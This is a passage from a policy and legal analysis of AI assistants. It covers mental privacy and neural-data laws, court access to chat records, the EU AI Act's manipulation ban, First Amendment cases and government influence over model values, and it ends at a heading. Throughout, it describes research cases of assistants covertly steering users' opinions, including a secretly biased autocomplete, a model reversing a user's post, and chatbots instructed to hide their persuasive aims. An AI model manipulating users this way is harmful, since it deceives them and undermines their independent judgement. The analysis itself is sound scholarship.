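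OpenAI could not easily have treated these users differently, either. Clowes and colleagues point out that a company has to study people closely to learn which resources have become part of their minds. A rule meant to protect minds would then require more surveillance of users. The public register avoids this problem because it covers every change, regardless of who depends on the model.

### Repairing faults

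A ban on altering extended minds without consent would also forbid repairs made without consent. Clowes and colleagues imagine a display that shows its wearer facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer fixes a bug that produces wrong answers. If the display is part of the wearer's mind, the manufacturer has changed her beliefs without asking, yet she would probably be annoyed if it had left the error. Security holes raise the same problem, because not fixing them leaves the device open to intruders. Asking for consent first also has a drawback, since the manufacturer would have to know who its users are and how to reach them.

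This is a convincing reply to the strict rule that Hernández-Orallo and Vold propose, but a much weaker defense of retiring GPT-4o. The basketball repair gives the wearer what she wanted from the display, and correcting an assistant that reverses the meaning of people's posts would do the same for a user who had asked it to keep his meaning. But withdrawing a model does not give its users more of what they chose it for.

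The hard cases lie between these two. A basketball score is right or wrong, but no such standard exists for how warm an assistant should be or how firmly it should disagree, so a developer could describe almost any change of values as a repair. It is better to judge the change against what users relied on the assistant to do than by the developer's description, although users of the same model rely on it for different things.

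A duty never to withdraw anything would go too far in the other direction. In another example from Clowes and colleagues, a company tests a memory app on a few people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to depend on it. The company then redesigns the app for millions of others and can no longer afford to maintain the original. Under an absolute right, the company could not abandon the first group, while weighing total benefits might allow it. Matilda Carter makes a similar point about LG, which announced in 2025 that it would end software updates for all its phones. She argues that each remaining user loses just as much, however few there are.

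An absolute duty would require OpenAI to run GPT-4o for as long as anyone depended on it. Developers would then have a strong reason to stop people from becoming dependent. OpenAI already instructs its assistant to discourage emotional reliance, and interrupts conversations with reminders to take a break. Bye and Kuhlmann object to both practices, but a right to keep one's assistant unchanged would probably make them more common.

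## Whether mental privacy laws cover what people tell an AI

An assistant can hold an unusually full record of its user's mind even if it isn't part of that mind. Someone who has worked through every important decision with a chatbot for a year has given the company a record of her plans, her doubts and the reasons she changed her mind. Several legislatures have recently passed laws on mental privacy, mostly in response to the neurorights campaign. The drafters were thinking of headsets and brain implants, so whether a law covers typed conversations depends on how it defines the data it protects.

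### Chile and the Emotiv headset

Chile amended its constitution in 2021. As Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains, the amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to give special protection to "brain activity" and "the information derived from it". Guido Girardi, one of the senators who proposed the amendment, later used it in court.

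SCJN's *Rol N° 105.065-2023 Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), a case summary from Mexico's Supreme Court, sets out the facts of Girardi's complaint against the American company Emotiv. Girardi had bought Emotiv's Insight, a consumer headset that records the brain's electrical activity. He opened an account on the company's cloud service, installed its software and recorded his brain activity. Because he had only the free licence, he could not export his recordings, but Emotiv kept them on its servers. He complained that somebody might identify him from the data or reuse them without permission, and that Emotiv would keep them for research even if he closed his account.

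Emotiv replied that he had expressly agreed to its terms and could withdraw his consent at any time. It added that its research data were anonymous, which would put them outside Chile's data protection law. In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino say they think Emotiv had only disguised the identities, and they note that it never explained how this would stop someone from working out whose data they were.

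In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi, unanimously according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation. It found a breach of his rights to mental integrity and privacy, and gave a lot of weight to Emotiv selling the headset without all the necessary authorisations and before the health authority had examined it. The Court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the device. It also told the health and customs authorities to ensure that the headset's sale, use and data handling complied with the law.

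The second part was harder to enforce. In 2024 the health authority concluded that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not market it for diagnosis or treatment, and that the authority's ordinary powers therefore did not cover it. As of April 2026, a bill with more detailed rules had passed the Senate and was before the Chamber of Deputies.

A court probably would not treat a chat as "information derived from" brain activity, because taken literally that phrase would cover anything a person writes using their brain, including a shopping list. The Emotiv judgment concerned recordings from sensors on a man's head. According to Stanford Law School, it is still unclear how Chilean law treats the scores and profiles that software calculates from such recordings. Those are much closer to brain activity than anything a user types.

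### Neural data in American state law

U.S. states have mostly legislated on mental privacy by adding "neural data" to the sensitive categories in existing privacy laws. These bills are popular with legislators. According to the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, California's bill passed both chambers with no votes against, and Montana's had one vote against in total.

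The definitions differ in two main ways. Some cover only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while others add the peripheral nerves that connect it to the rest of the body. Some expressly exclude information that does not come from the nervous system.

| State | In force from | What the law covers | Express exclusion of non-neural information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity that a device can process, if used or meant to be used to identify someone | None |
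| California | January 2025 | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity | Anything "inferred from nonneural information" |
| Montana | October 2025 | Information captured by neurotechnology, measurements of either system, or data "associated with neural activity" | Physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of central nervous activity | None |
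| Vermont | January 2028 | Measurements of central nervous activity | None |

California's and Montana's laws clearly exclude chats, because they don't cover what a company infers from non-neural information, such as concluding from a woman's messages that she is anxious. Montana's exclusion of movement would also cover typing. Its law applies only to organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, suggests that legislators may have accidentally carried this limit over from the genetic privacy law they were amending.

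The other three states have no such exclusion, but this makes little difference to a chat. Their definitions all depend on measuring nervous system activity, which an assistant doesn't do when it reads a message. Victory notes that typing relies on signals from the brain to the hands, so a very broad definition could turn keyboard use into neural data, and thinks regulating it this way could be unworkable. Even under that definition, the protected information would be how a user's fingers moved, not the content of a message such as "I want to leave my husband."

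The narrow scope was deliberate. According to the Neurorights Foundation, all four states that had such laws by mid-2025 considered protecting information that companies infer from other body sensors, and rejected the idea. The foundation advises other states against trying because it considers this information much less sensitive, and it warns that each kind has its own industry ready to oppose the bill. In June 2025, the American Medical Association adopted a policy against widening the definition, arguing that inferred data are a distinct category that needs its own rules.

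The MIND Act, a bill that three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, takes a slightly wider approach. It would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to protect neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and tone of voice. The bill would not itself give users any rights over their data.

### What Vermont took out of its neurorights bill

Vermont passed two relevant acts in 2026. The one whose title sounds closer to this subject is the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), usually known by its bill number, H.814. It recognises everyone's rights to freedom of thought, "mental and neural data privacy", and protection from unauthorised "manipulation of an individual's brain activity".

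The act defines none of these terms, gives companies no duties and sets no penalties. Its provisions on AI concern health care, human services, education and the work of a state advisory council. It contains nothing about an assistant that steers its user's opinions. Such an assistant arguably manipulates brain activity, but so does every conversation, and the act offers no way to distinguish the two.

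Vermont's bill was much stronger when it was introduced. It named cognitive liberty as a right, required written consent before anyone recorded neural data from a brain-computer interface, and set penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It also restricted "consciousness bypass", the use of neurotechnology to manipulate a person's brain with electrical or optical stimuli without their awareness. Even this version would not have covered a chatbot, because it defined neurotechnology as something with a direct connection to the nervous system.

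Another part of the original bill, far more relevant to assistants, covered chatbots that offer something like psychotherapy. It barred their suppliers from using what a person typed to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, though suppliers could still advertise the chatbot itself. Any advertisement in the conversation needed a clear label. These rules limited how a company could use a private conversation to influence a person, whether or not the information came from a brain.

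The enacted version dropped all of this and replaced cognitive liberty with non-discrimination in neurotechnology in its list of rights. The legislature instead asked the advisory council to recommend protections and definitions by 15 January 2027.

### Sensitive facts in an ordinary chat

The second act does more for people who talk to an AI because it is a general privacy law, not because of its definition of neural data. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026), or S.71, covers any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person, including inferences. Its sensitive categories include data that reveal religious beliefs or a mental health condition, however the company obtained them.

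Suppose a user tells her assistant about her panic attacks and asks whether to mention them to her priest. She has revealed a health condition and probably a religion. From 2028, a company covered by the act will need her consent to process this information, and may process it only as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent, and neither does agreeing because of a dark pattern, which the act defines as an interface that substantially impairs the user's autonomy or choice. She will also be able to see, correct and delete what the company holds about her. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* says her right of access extends to the inferences the company has drawn.

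The act applies to any company that handles sensitive data on at least 3,000 Vermont consumers, however small its revenue, so the company behind a popular assistant would easily be covered. But the act does not protect people acting as employees, so someone whose employer makes her write with an assistant has no rights under it for those conversations. Users cannot sue, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

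It is also unclear how far the act stops a developer from training models on chats. *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, considers whether a company that sells a focus-training app could use its customers' neural data to improve the app's AI. It finds a credible argument that the company could, because the customers signed up for that product, but the act does not settle the question. The same test applies to sensitive facts in a chat. A developer would probably also invoke the act's exception for some internal product improvement.

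The main problem for the man who wrote a post against gun control is that Vermont's list of sensitive data does not include political opinions. The law treats his views on guns as ordinary personal data and protects them less than his religion or his bank login. By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats political opinions and philosophical beliefs as special categories of data, which companies may process only under specific exceptions such as explicit consent.

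Two of Vermont's other definitions leave room for steering users. Users may opt out of profiling, but only where it contributes to a decision to grant or refuse them something important, such as a loan, a home, a job or health care. This opt-out does not cover profiling someone to argue with them more effectively. Users may also opt out of targeted advertising, which the act defines as advertising based on a person's activity across other companies' websites and apps. That definition does not cover a bookshop's chatbot recommending a sponsored novel because of what the customer has just told it.

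Delaware has gone further on inferences. Its governor signed amendments to the state's privacy law on 2 September 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before Vermont's act. The amendments add neural data to the sensitive categories. The more important change for AI assistants is that an inference becomes sensitive when a company uses it "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). If software concludes from a user's late-night messages and missed meals that he is depressed, that conclusion is sensitive even if he never mentioned depression. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* notes that residents will also have a right to see such inferences.

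Colorado had taken a similar step in the rules that implement its privacy law. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) summarises a rule that companies must get consent to process sensitive inferences, with some exceptions for people over 13. This rule may therefore protect a Colorado user more than the state's neural data law does, since that law applies only to data used to identify people. Victory doubts that it covers much, because companies do not currently use neural data that way.

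### Whether the source of the data should matter

The current line between neural and other data is hard to defend if the aim is to protect what people think and feel. A headband's score for its wearer's concentration is protected, but a diary-like conversation in which she explains why she can't concentrate is not, at least as neural data, although it reveals far more. Victory similarly argues that if a company combines heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech to infer someone's emotions, the result can be as revealing as a measurement of the nervous system. Treating brain data as unique reflects what critics call neuroessentialism, and can exaggerate what brain devices can do, since no current device simply reads thoughts.

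In 2024, Ienca, Farahany and Patrick Magee proposed a broader category in the journal *Neuron*, "cognitive biometric data", which covers neural data and readings from other sensors that companies can use to infer mental states. This would close the gap for smart watches and eye trackers. It would not clearly cover a typed conversation, which involves no sensor. But their reasoning is hard to limit to sensors, because if a racing pulse deserves protection for what it may reveal about fear, the message "I'm frightened" deserves at least as much.

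Protecting every inference about a mental state would be a problem because assistants need to make them. An assistant can't answer a vague question without working out what the user wants to know, or explain something well without noticing when she is confused. Requiring consent for each inference would interrupt almost every reply, while a single consent at the start would authorise nearly anything. Delaware's rule is more practical because it depends on what the company uses the inference to reveal. An assistant could still guess that its user is confused about mortgages, but a company that classified her as having dementia would need her consent.

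Some proposals regulate the use directly. California's AB 1883, one of nine neural data bills that Cooley (2026) counted in the first six weeks of the year, would forbid employers to use surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognize emotions. Being monitored for boredom affects a worker in much the same way whether the tool reads her brain activity or her face.

Bublitz, whose account of cognitive liberty is tied to neurotools, argued in a 2022 article against adopting any of the rights proposed by the neurorights campaign. He thought the campaign contributed to rights inflation, exaggerated what is special about the brain and ignored existing legal scholarship. He also argued that none of the proposed rights met the standards scholars use to assess new human rights. He thought lawyers would do better to develop the rights that already protect the mind.

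The Chilean case gives his side some support. Stanford Law School reports that some commentators think ordinary privacy and data protection law could have justified much of the result. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues agree that the Court could have classified Girardi's brain data as sensitive under the existing statute. They still favour neurorights, because data protection law treats pieces of data separately and doesn't do enough to address what someone can work out by combining them.

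That is a real weakness in older laws, and it applies to chats as much as to brain scans. A hundred harmless messages can together reveal an illness that none of them mentions. Delaware dealt with this by changing its definition of sensitive data, without creating a new human right. A state could protect the political views people confide to an assistant by adding political opinions to its list of sensitive data. Bublitz seems mostly right about chat records. Ordinary privacy laws already cover them and are easier to extend than laws based on neurorights, which do not.

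International standards do not change this. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to regulate neurotechnology products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. A UNESCO recommendation guides national laws but does not bind states as a treaty does, and a user could not sue a company for ignoring it.

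### Chat records in court

In Europe, a chat linked to an identifiable user is almost certainly personal data, a term the EU's Court of Justice interprets very broadly. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues cite the Court's 2017 judgment in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his failed exam paper. The Court held that his written answers were personal data, partly because such answers can reflect a candidate's thought processes and judgement. Most long conversations with an assistant can also reflect how the user thinks and judges. In 2022 the Court also accepted that data can belong to a special category because of what they reveal indirectly, in a case where the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation.

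Data protection law mainly limits what companies do with records for their own purposes. It does not keep the records secret from a court, and Vermont's act has exceptions for subpoenas and official investigations. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted it as evidence. OpenAI's duty to keep new records under the order ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the newspapers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the case, and most had no reason to expect it to affect their chats.

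Attorney-client privilege usually keeps what someone tells a lawyer about a crime out of court, but telling an AI assistant is riskier. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case, the defendant used Anthropic's Claude to work on his defence, then sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could use the documents. Claude was not a lawyer, the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass data to the authorities, so the defendant could not reasonably have expected confidentiality.

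A Michigan court took a different approach the same month. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer had prepared her case with ChatGPT, and the company wanted to see her exchanges with it. The magistrate judge refused. American law protects material that people prepare for litigation unless they disclose it to an opponent or make it likely that an opponent will get it. The judge reasoned that AI programs are tools, not people one discloses things to.

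The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because they rested largely on different legal protections and Heppner had lawyers who could have directed his work. But the judges also saw the assistant differently. Rakoff treated typing to Claude as telling an outsider, while the Michigan judge treated typing to ChatGPT as using a notebook, a contrast that resembles the philosophical dispute over Otto's notebook. Neither decision binds other courts or suggests a general privilege for conversations with an AI. A user who confides in an assistant about her marriage would need some other ground for keeping the conversation out of a divorce case.

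### Private memory and the values in the model

Suppose a legislature classed everything a person tells an assistant as sensitive, gave it the same privilege as a conversation with a lawyer, and required companies to encrypt the assistant's memory so that only the user could open it. A platform could then no longer search a user's conversations for signs of loneliness and sell the result to advertisers, or build a list of users who were wavering before an election.

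The assistant would still need to read the memory to use it. In the audit of Grok, the model tailored its answers about guns using only the current conversation, and no company employee had to see anything. Encryption would not prevent this kind of tailoring, though a user could prevent some of it by deleting the memory or switching the memory off.

Even that would leave the model's biases in place. In the experiments, personal information made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, and the biased autocomplete favored the same side for every user. If the man with the gun-control post deleted his history and opened a new account under a false name, the company would know nothing about him, but the model could still reverse the position of his next post.

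## Which of these duties bind private AI companies

The man with the gun-control post could not bring a human rights case against the model's developer over the reversed edit. The treaties that protect freedom of thought are agreements between states, and the international courts and committees that apply them hear complaints against states. He would have to argue that his government had failed to protect him, or find an ordinary law that the developer had broken. Governments owe him some protection, but very few laws that bind companies directly fit his complaint.

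### What states and companies owe to users

A state can violate a human right by standing aside while private people infringe it. In 1999, Orthodox extremists attacked a meeting of Jehovah's Witnesses in Tbilisi, and the police refused to intervene. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2007 that Georgia had violated Article 9 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of thought as well as religion. A user could similarly argue that a government fails its citizens if it lets companies covertly steer them. That case would be hard to win because a government can respond to a biased chatbot in many ways and courts generally let it choose, whereas the police in Tbilisi had one obvious response.

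States may also have a broader duty to create good conditions for thought, which ODIHR calls an "enabling environment". In its brief, ODIHR asks states to monitor the influence of large technology companies, keep competition fair, train developers in human rights and strengthen independent institutions. A government could, for example, pay an independent body to measure the leanings of popular AI assistants and publish the results, without telling any developer what its model should favour. Fair competition might not help much if rival assistants learned the same leanings from the same internet data, because a user who disliked one assistant's opinions would gain little by switching.

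Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company has a responsibility to respect human rights, whether or not its government requires it to. It should look for ways its business might harm people's rights, act on what it finds and report on the results. A developer that followed the principles would test its model for political leanings before release. But the principles are not law, and a user cannot sue a company for ignoring them.

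Attempts to turn this responsibility into law have been limited. A 2024 EU directive requires very large companies to check for human rights harms, including interference with freedom of thought. Lawmakers have since cut the number of companies it covers and delayed its duties until 2029. The directive mainly concerns companies' own operations and suppliers, so it may not cover a product's effects on its users. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights binds only the states that ratify it, and gives them considerable choice in how they deal with private companies.

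### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act does bind companies directly. Its Article 5(1)(a) is much closer to a general ban on AI manipulation than anything in human rights law. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company breaks the rule if its AI system:

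1. uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. materially distorts people's behaviour with them, or aims to;
3. does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have; and
4. causes significant harm as a result, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies only when all four elements are present. The European Commission explained them in guidelines in February 2025. It wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they are the best indication so far of how regulators will apply the rule.

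Two assistants from the experiments make useful test cases. One is the autocomplete that researchers secretly set to favour standardised testing, treated here as if it were a commercial product. The other is an ordinary model that nudges its users' posts towards feminism because of something in its training.

The biased autocomplete probably uses a forbidden technique. The guidelines describe subliminal techniques as those that influence a person without their awareness, including their "value- and opinion-formation". They describe manipulative techniques as those that undermine free choice, often by exploiting cognitive biases. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, which fits the autocomplete well because warnings did not reduce its effect.

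The ordinary model is a harder case. The guidelines do not require anyone to intend the manipulation, since they accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. But they exclude behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A slight bias that nobody planned seems incidental, at least until the developer has measured it and failed to act on it.

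An assistant that openly argues against rent control would normally be persuading people lawfully. According to the guidelines, persuasion means being open about the system's aims, giving accurate information and letting people judge it for themselves. The persuasive chatbots in the experiments would have trouble meeting that description, because several had instructions to hide their aim and the more persuasive ones tended to be less accurate.

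Distortion of behaviour is harder to establish. It requires a substantial effect, beyond a "minor influence". A regulator must show that the technique could have such an effect on an average member of the group it reached, but not that anyone's behaviour changed. The experiment found a shift of almost half a point on a five-point scale after one short essay, which could count as either substantial or minor. But that shift was in opinion, and the ban concerns behaviour.

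The guidelines help users a little here, because they count interference with "opinion- and belief-formation" as a way of impairing someone's decisions. The user must still make a different decision, for example about how to vote. The man with the gun-control post did so if he published the edited version without noticing that it said the opposite of what he meant, since he would not have published it had he understood it.

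His case would probably fail on the harm requirement. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and do not treat a changed political opinion as harmful in itself. Damage to society and the number of people affected can add weight to a case, but the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant". An assistant that changed the result of a referendum by slightly influencing 100,000 people might therefore not have harmed any of them in the required sense.

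Whether Article 5 bans a manipulative system depends heavily on harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They place it outside the ban because the smokers suffer only temporary discomfort and gain in the long run. Under Shaheed's reading of freedom of thought, these good results would not necessarily excuse the chatbot. Article 5 prohibits a much smaller class of manipulation than that reading covers, and steering people towards a respectable political view will usually fall outside the ban.

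EU consumer law gives shoppers stronger protection because it forbids misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm. A regulator needs to show only that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a buying decision they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it deceptively. Recital 29 of the AI Act says that lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. Still, a user has a more promising complaint under EU law if their chatbot secretly promoted a sponsored novel than if it secretly promoted a position on abortion.

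### Gaps in the rest of EU law

Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss Article 5, but they examine the other provisions likely to apply in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. They conclude that a model that slants its users' posts is "problematic" but "still legal".

| Provision | What it requires | Why it probably misses a political lean |
|---|---|---|
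| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models must document their tests and tell companies that build on a model about its limits | It is unclear whether they must test for leans or report them |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" | The examples are illegal, false or discriminatory content spreading widely, and a slanted edit need not be any of these |
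| AI Act, Annex III | Strict rules apply to AI systems intended to influence elections or voting | Nobody offers a writing assistant for that purpose |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Companies must label deepfakes, and some AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Most platforms are not publishing text for that purpose |
| DSA, Article 34 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users must assess risks to human rights, public debate and elections | Nobody has shown that slanted edits cause such effects |

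The conclusion about the DSA is the most open to challenge. Article 34 covers "negative effects on civic discourse", which need not involve falsehoods, and requires platforms to investigate risks before anyone has proved harm. The Commission could reasonably ask X to assess its guideline about "mainstream narratives". Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that slanted edits could affect public debate and voting, but think a judge is unlikely to call this a systemic risk without more research.

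Even a favourable reading of the DSA would leave out many personal assistants. The law applies to AI built into a large platform, such as an "Explain this post" feature. Whether it covers an assistant that someone uses privately to write letters is less clear, because the DSA was designed for services that carry or find other people's content. Enforcement is also slow and politically contested. The EU's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in 2025, was partly for denying researchers access to data, which outsiders need to detect this kind of bias.

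The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so Tsirtsis and colleagues' description of it as "not yet in force" is out of date. Companies have had to obey the bans in Article 5 since February 2025, and the powers to enforce those bans began on 2 August 2026. As recently as May, member states were still choosing the authorities that would use those powers.

The EU amended the Act this year through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postponed the strict rules in Annex III until 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Until then, those rules do not apply even to a tool that a company openly sells for influencing voters. The amendment also added two bans that do not concern opinions and apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate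 images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material.

The bans on manipulation were up for review too. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found only one likely gap in Article 5, sexual imagery. Most member states saw no need for changes, mainly because they had no experience of enforcing the bans. The Commission also decided against a ban on AI-generated personas in political messaging. It left open whether some political disinformation tools count as systems for influencing elections, and deferred that question to its guidelines on high-risk AI. Those guidelines were still a draft in July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

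The review could hardly have detected a subtle bias in an assistant, because the Commission searched a database of 3,791 reported AI incidents that came mostly from the media. A fake nude image or a fraud can make the news, but a slight bias across millions of edited posts appears only when someone compares averages, so nobody could report it as an incident.

### Whether an assistant's values are the company's speech

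The First Amendment binds the government but not private companies, so a user cannot invoke it against an AI developer. American companies may also have rights of their own that conflict with those of their users. For example, a developer can invoke the First Amendment to challenge a law that tells it which values to build into its AI.

The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media companies could remove or demote posts, because legislators believed the companies were suppressing conservatives. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but the majority explained that a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards is expressing itself, much like a newspaper editor. On this view, the government has no business trying to "un-bias"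 expression it considers biased.

A developer could argue that training an assistant resembles editing. Choosing the values in Claude's constitution looks at least as expressive as choosing which posts to show. If courts agree, an American law requiring political neutrality from every assistant would be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

The argument that a model's lean is the company's own speech is weaker when nobody chose that lean. In *Moody*, the majority expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model. A developer that tries to avoid blame for steering users by calling its model's lean an accident of the training data makes that lean harder to defend as its own speech.

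The first prominent test involving a chatbot was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead and wrote that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question.

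A developer that claims its assistant's output as its own speech may also find it harder to disclaim responsibility for the effects of that output. American law largely shields websites from liability for what other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. In August 2024, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so this protection did not cover them.

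A disclosure rule would have a better chance in American courts than a ban on steering, because the government can often require companies to state plain facts about their products. But in September 2024 an appeals court blocked most of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation, because it thought the law forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A rule that made a developer declare "this assistant favours gun control" might meet the same objection. A requirement to publish the assistant's instructions and test results would be easier to defend.

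### The user's right to receive ideas and use AI

Users have their own free speech claim, which does not depend on whether a machine can speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The foreign publishers' rights were doubtful, but the Court protected the American readers. On the same reasoning, a user could have a right to receive an assistant's answers even if neither the model nor its developer has a right to give them. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could defend itself by asserting its users' right to receive speech.

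The freedom to use tools that affect the mind, which is half of cognitive liberty, would also weigh against a government banning assistants or allowing only a few approved ones.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. State government restrictions on this ability that infringe the rights to property or free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is similar to the demanding test American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content.

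The Montana act gives users no claim against a developer. Someone who runs an open model on her own computer could use the act to challenge a state ban on that model, but not to make OpenAI remove a political lean from ChatGPT or stop ChatGPT from refusing her requests. Developers also own and use computing resources, so the act could help a company challenge a state law against steering. The right to receive ideas similarly stops the government from coming between a willing supplier and a reader, but does not require anyone to supply what the reader wants.

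### When a government chooses the opinions

Governments have begun to influence the values of assistants directly. In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. Companies can disclose the instructions and evaluations behind their models as part of showing that they comply.

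The order governs what agencies buy, and a government is normally free to decide what its own software should do. The order does not apply to an assistant that a private person uses at home. But training separate models is expensive, so a developer that wants government contracts has a reason to adjust the model everybody uses. If it did, users would get an assistant whose values had shifted to please the government, and they would have no law to challenge.

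A dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic in early 2026 showed how a buyer can apply more pressure. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the department had every right to stop using the models over these limits, and that it could reasonably fear depending on a supplier who might cut it off. The department went further and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other customers. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that they probably punished the company for publicly criticising the government. The dispute was about limits on harmful uses, but a government could use the same methods to change an assistant's political opinions.

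China regulates the opinions that AI services express. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. Under a technical standard for testing this, developers must keep a bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also keep a bank of acceptable questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a model that avoided politics altogether could fail.

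Freedom of thought is a much more direct objection to such state rules than to a developer's own choices, because the right primarily binds states. A state's rules also apply to every lawful assistant in the country, so users cannot escape them by changing products, and the same government controls the police and the courts. *Barnette* addressed this danger of officials deciding what people should believe. A company may have a right to express opinions through its product, but a government has no right to impose its opinions on citizens.

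In practice, a user would struggle to find a court that would hear the claim. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 18 does not bind China as a treaty obligation. The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that Americans cannot rely directly on its main articles in court, so they would have to use the First Amendment instead.

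The difference between companies and states would shrink if a handful of developers supplied nearly every assistant and all their assistants had the same slant. Switching products would then help users no more than it does under a government mandate, and the state's duty to protect its citizens would become more urgent. The state could still act without choosing which opinions assistants promote. The EU's ban on manipulation applies equally to an assistant that covertly promotes gun control and one that covertly opposes it, whereas the American order condemns one ideology by name.

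## Which developer-set values safety requires

A law that bans covert steering towards either side of the gun debate must still let developers train a model to refuse to help make a nerve agent. Lawmakers would therefore have to separate the values that make a personal assistant safe from those its developer merely prefers. Sorting these values by purpose works better than sorting them by method, because refusals can block both nerve agent recipes and speeches against gun control. This only works if somebody checks the purpose a developer claims against what the model does.

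| Purpose | Example | Does safety need it? | Does it touch the user's opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting other people | Removing cyberattack material from the training data | Yes | Rarely |
| Making the model trustworthy | Training it to be honest and accept human oversight | Yes | A little, through general ethics |
| Protecting the user | Not agreeing with a delusion | Yes | Yes, on a few dangerous beliefs |
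| Improving the user's choices | Steering a shopper towards a cheaper car | No | Yes |
| Serving the company | Promoting sponsored novels | No | Often |

### Protecting other people

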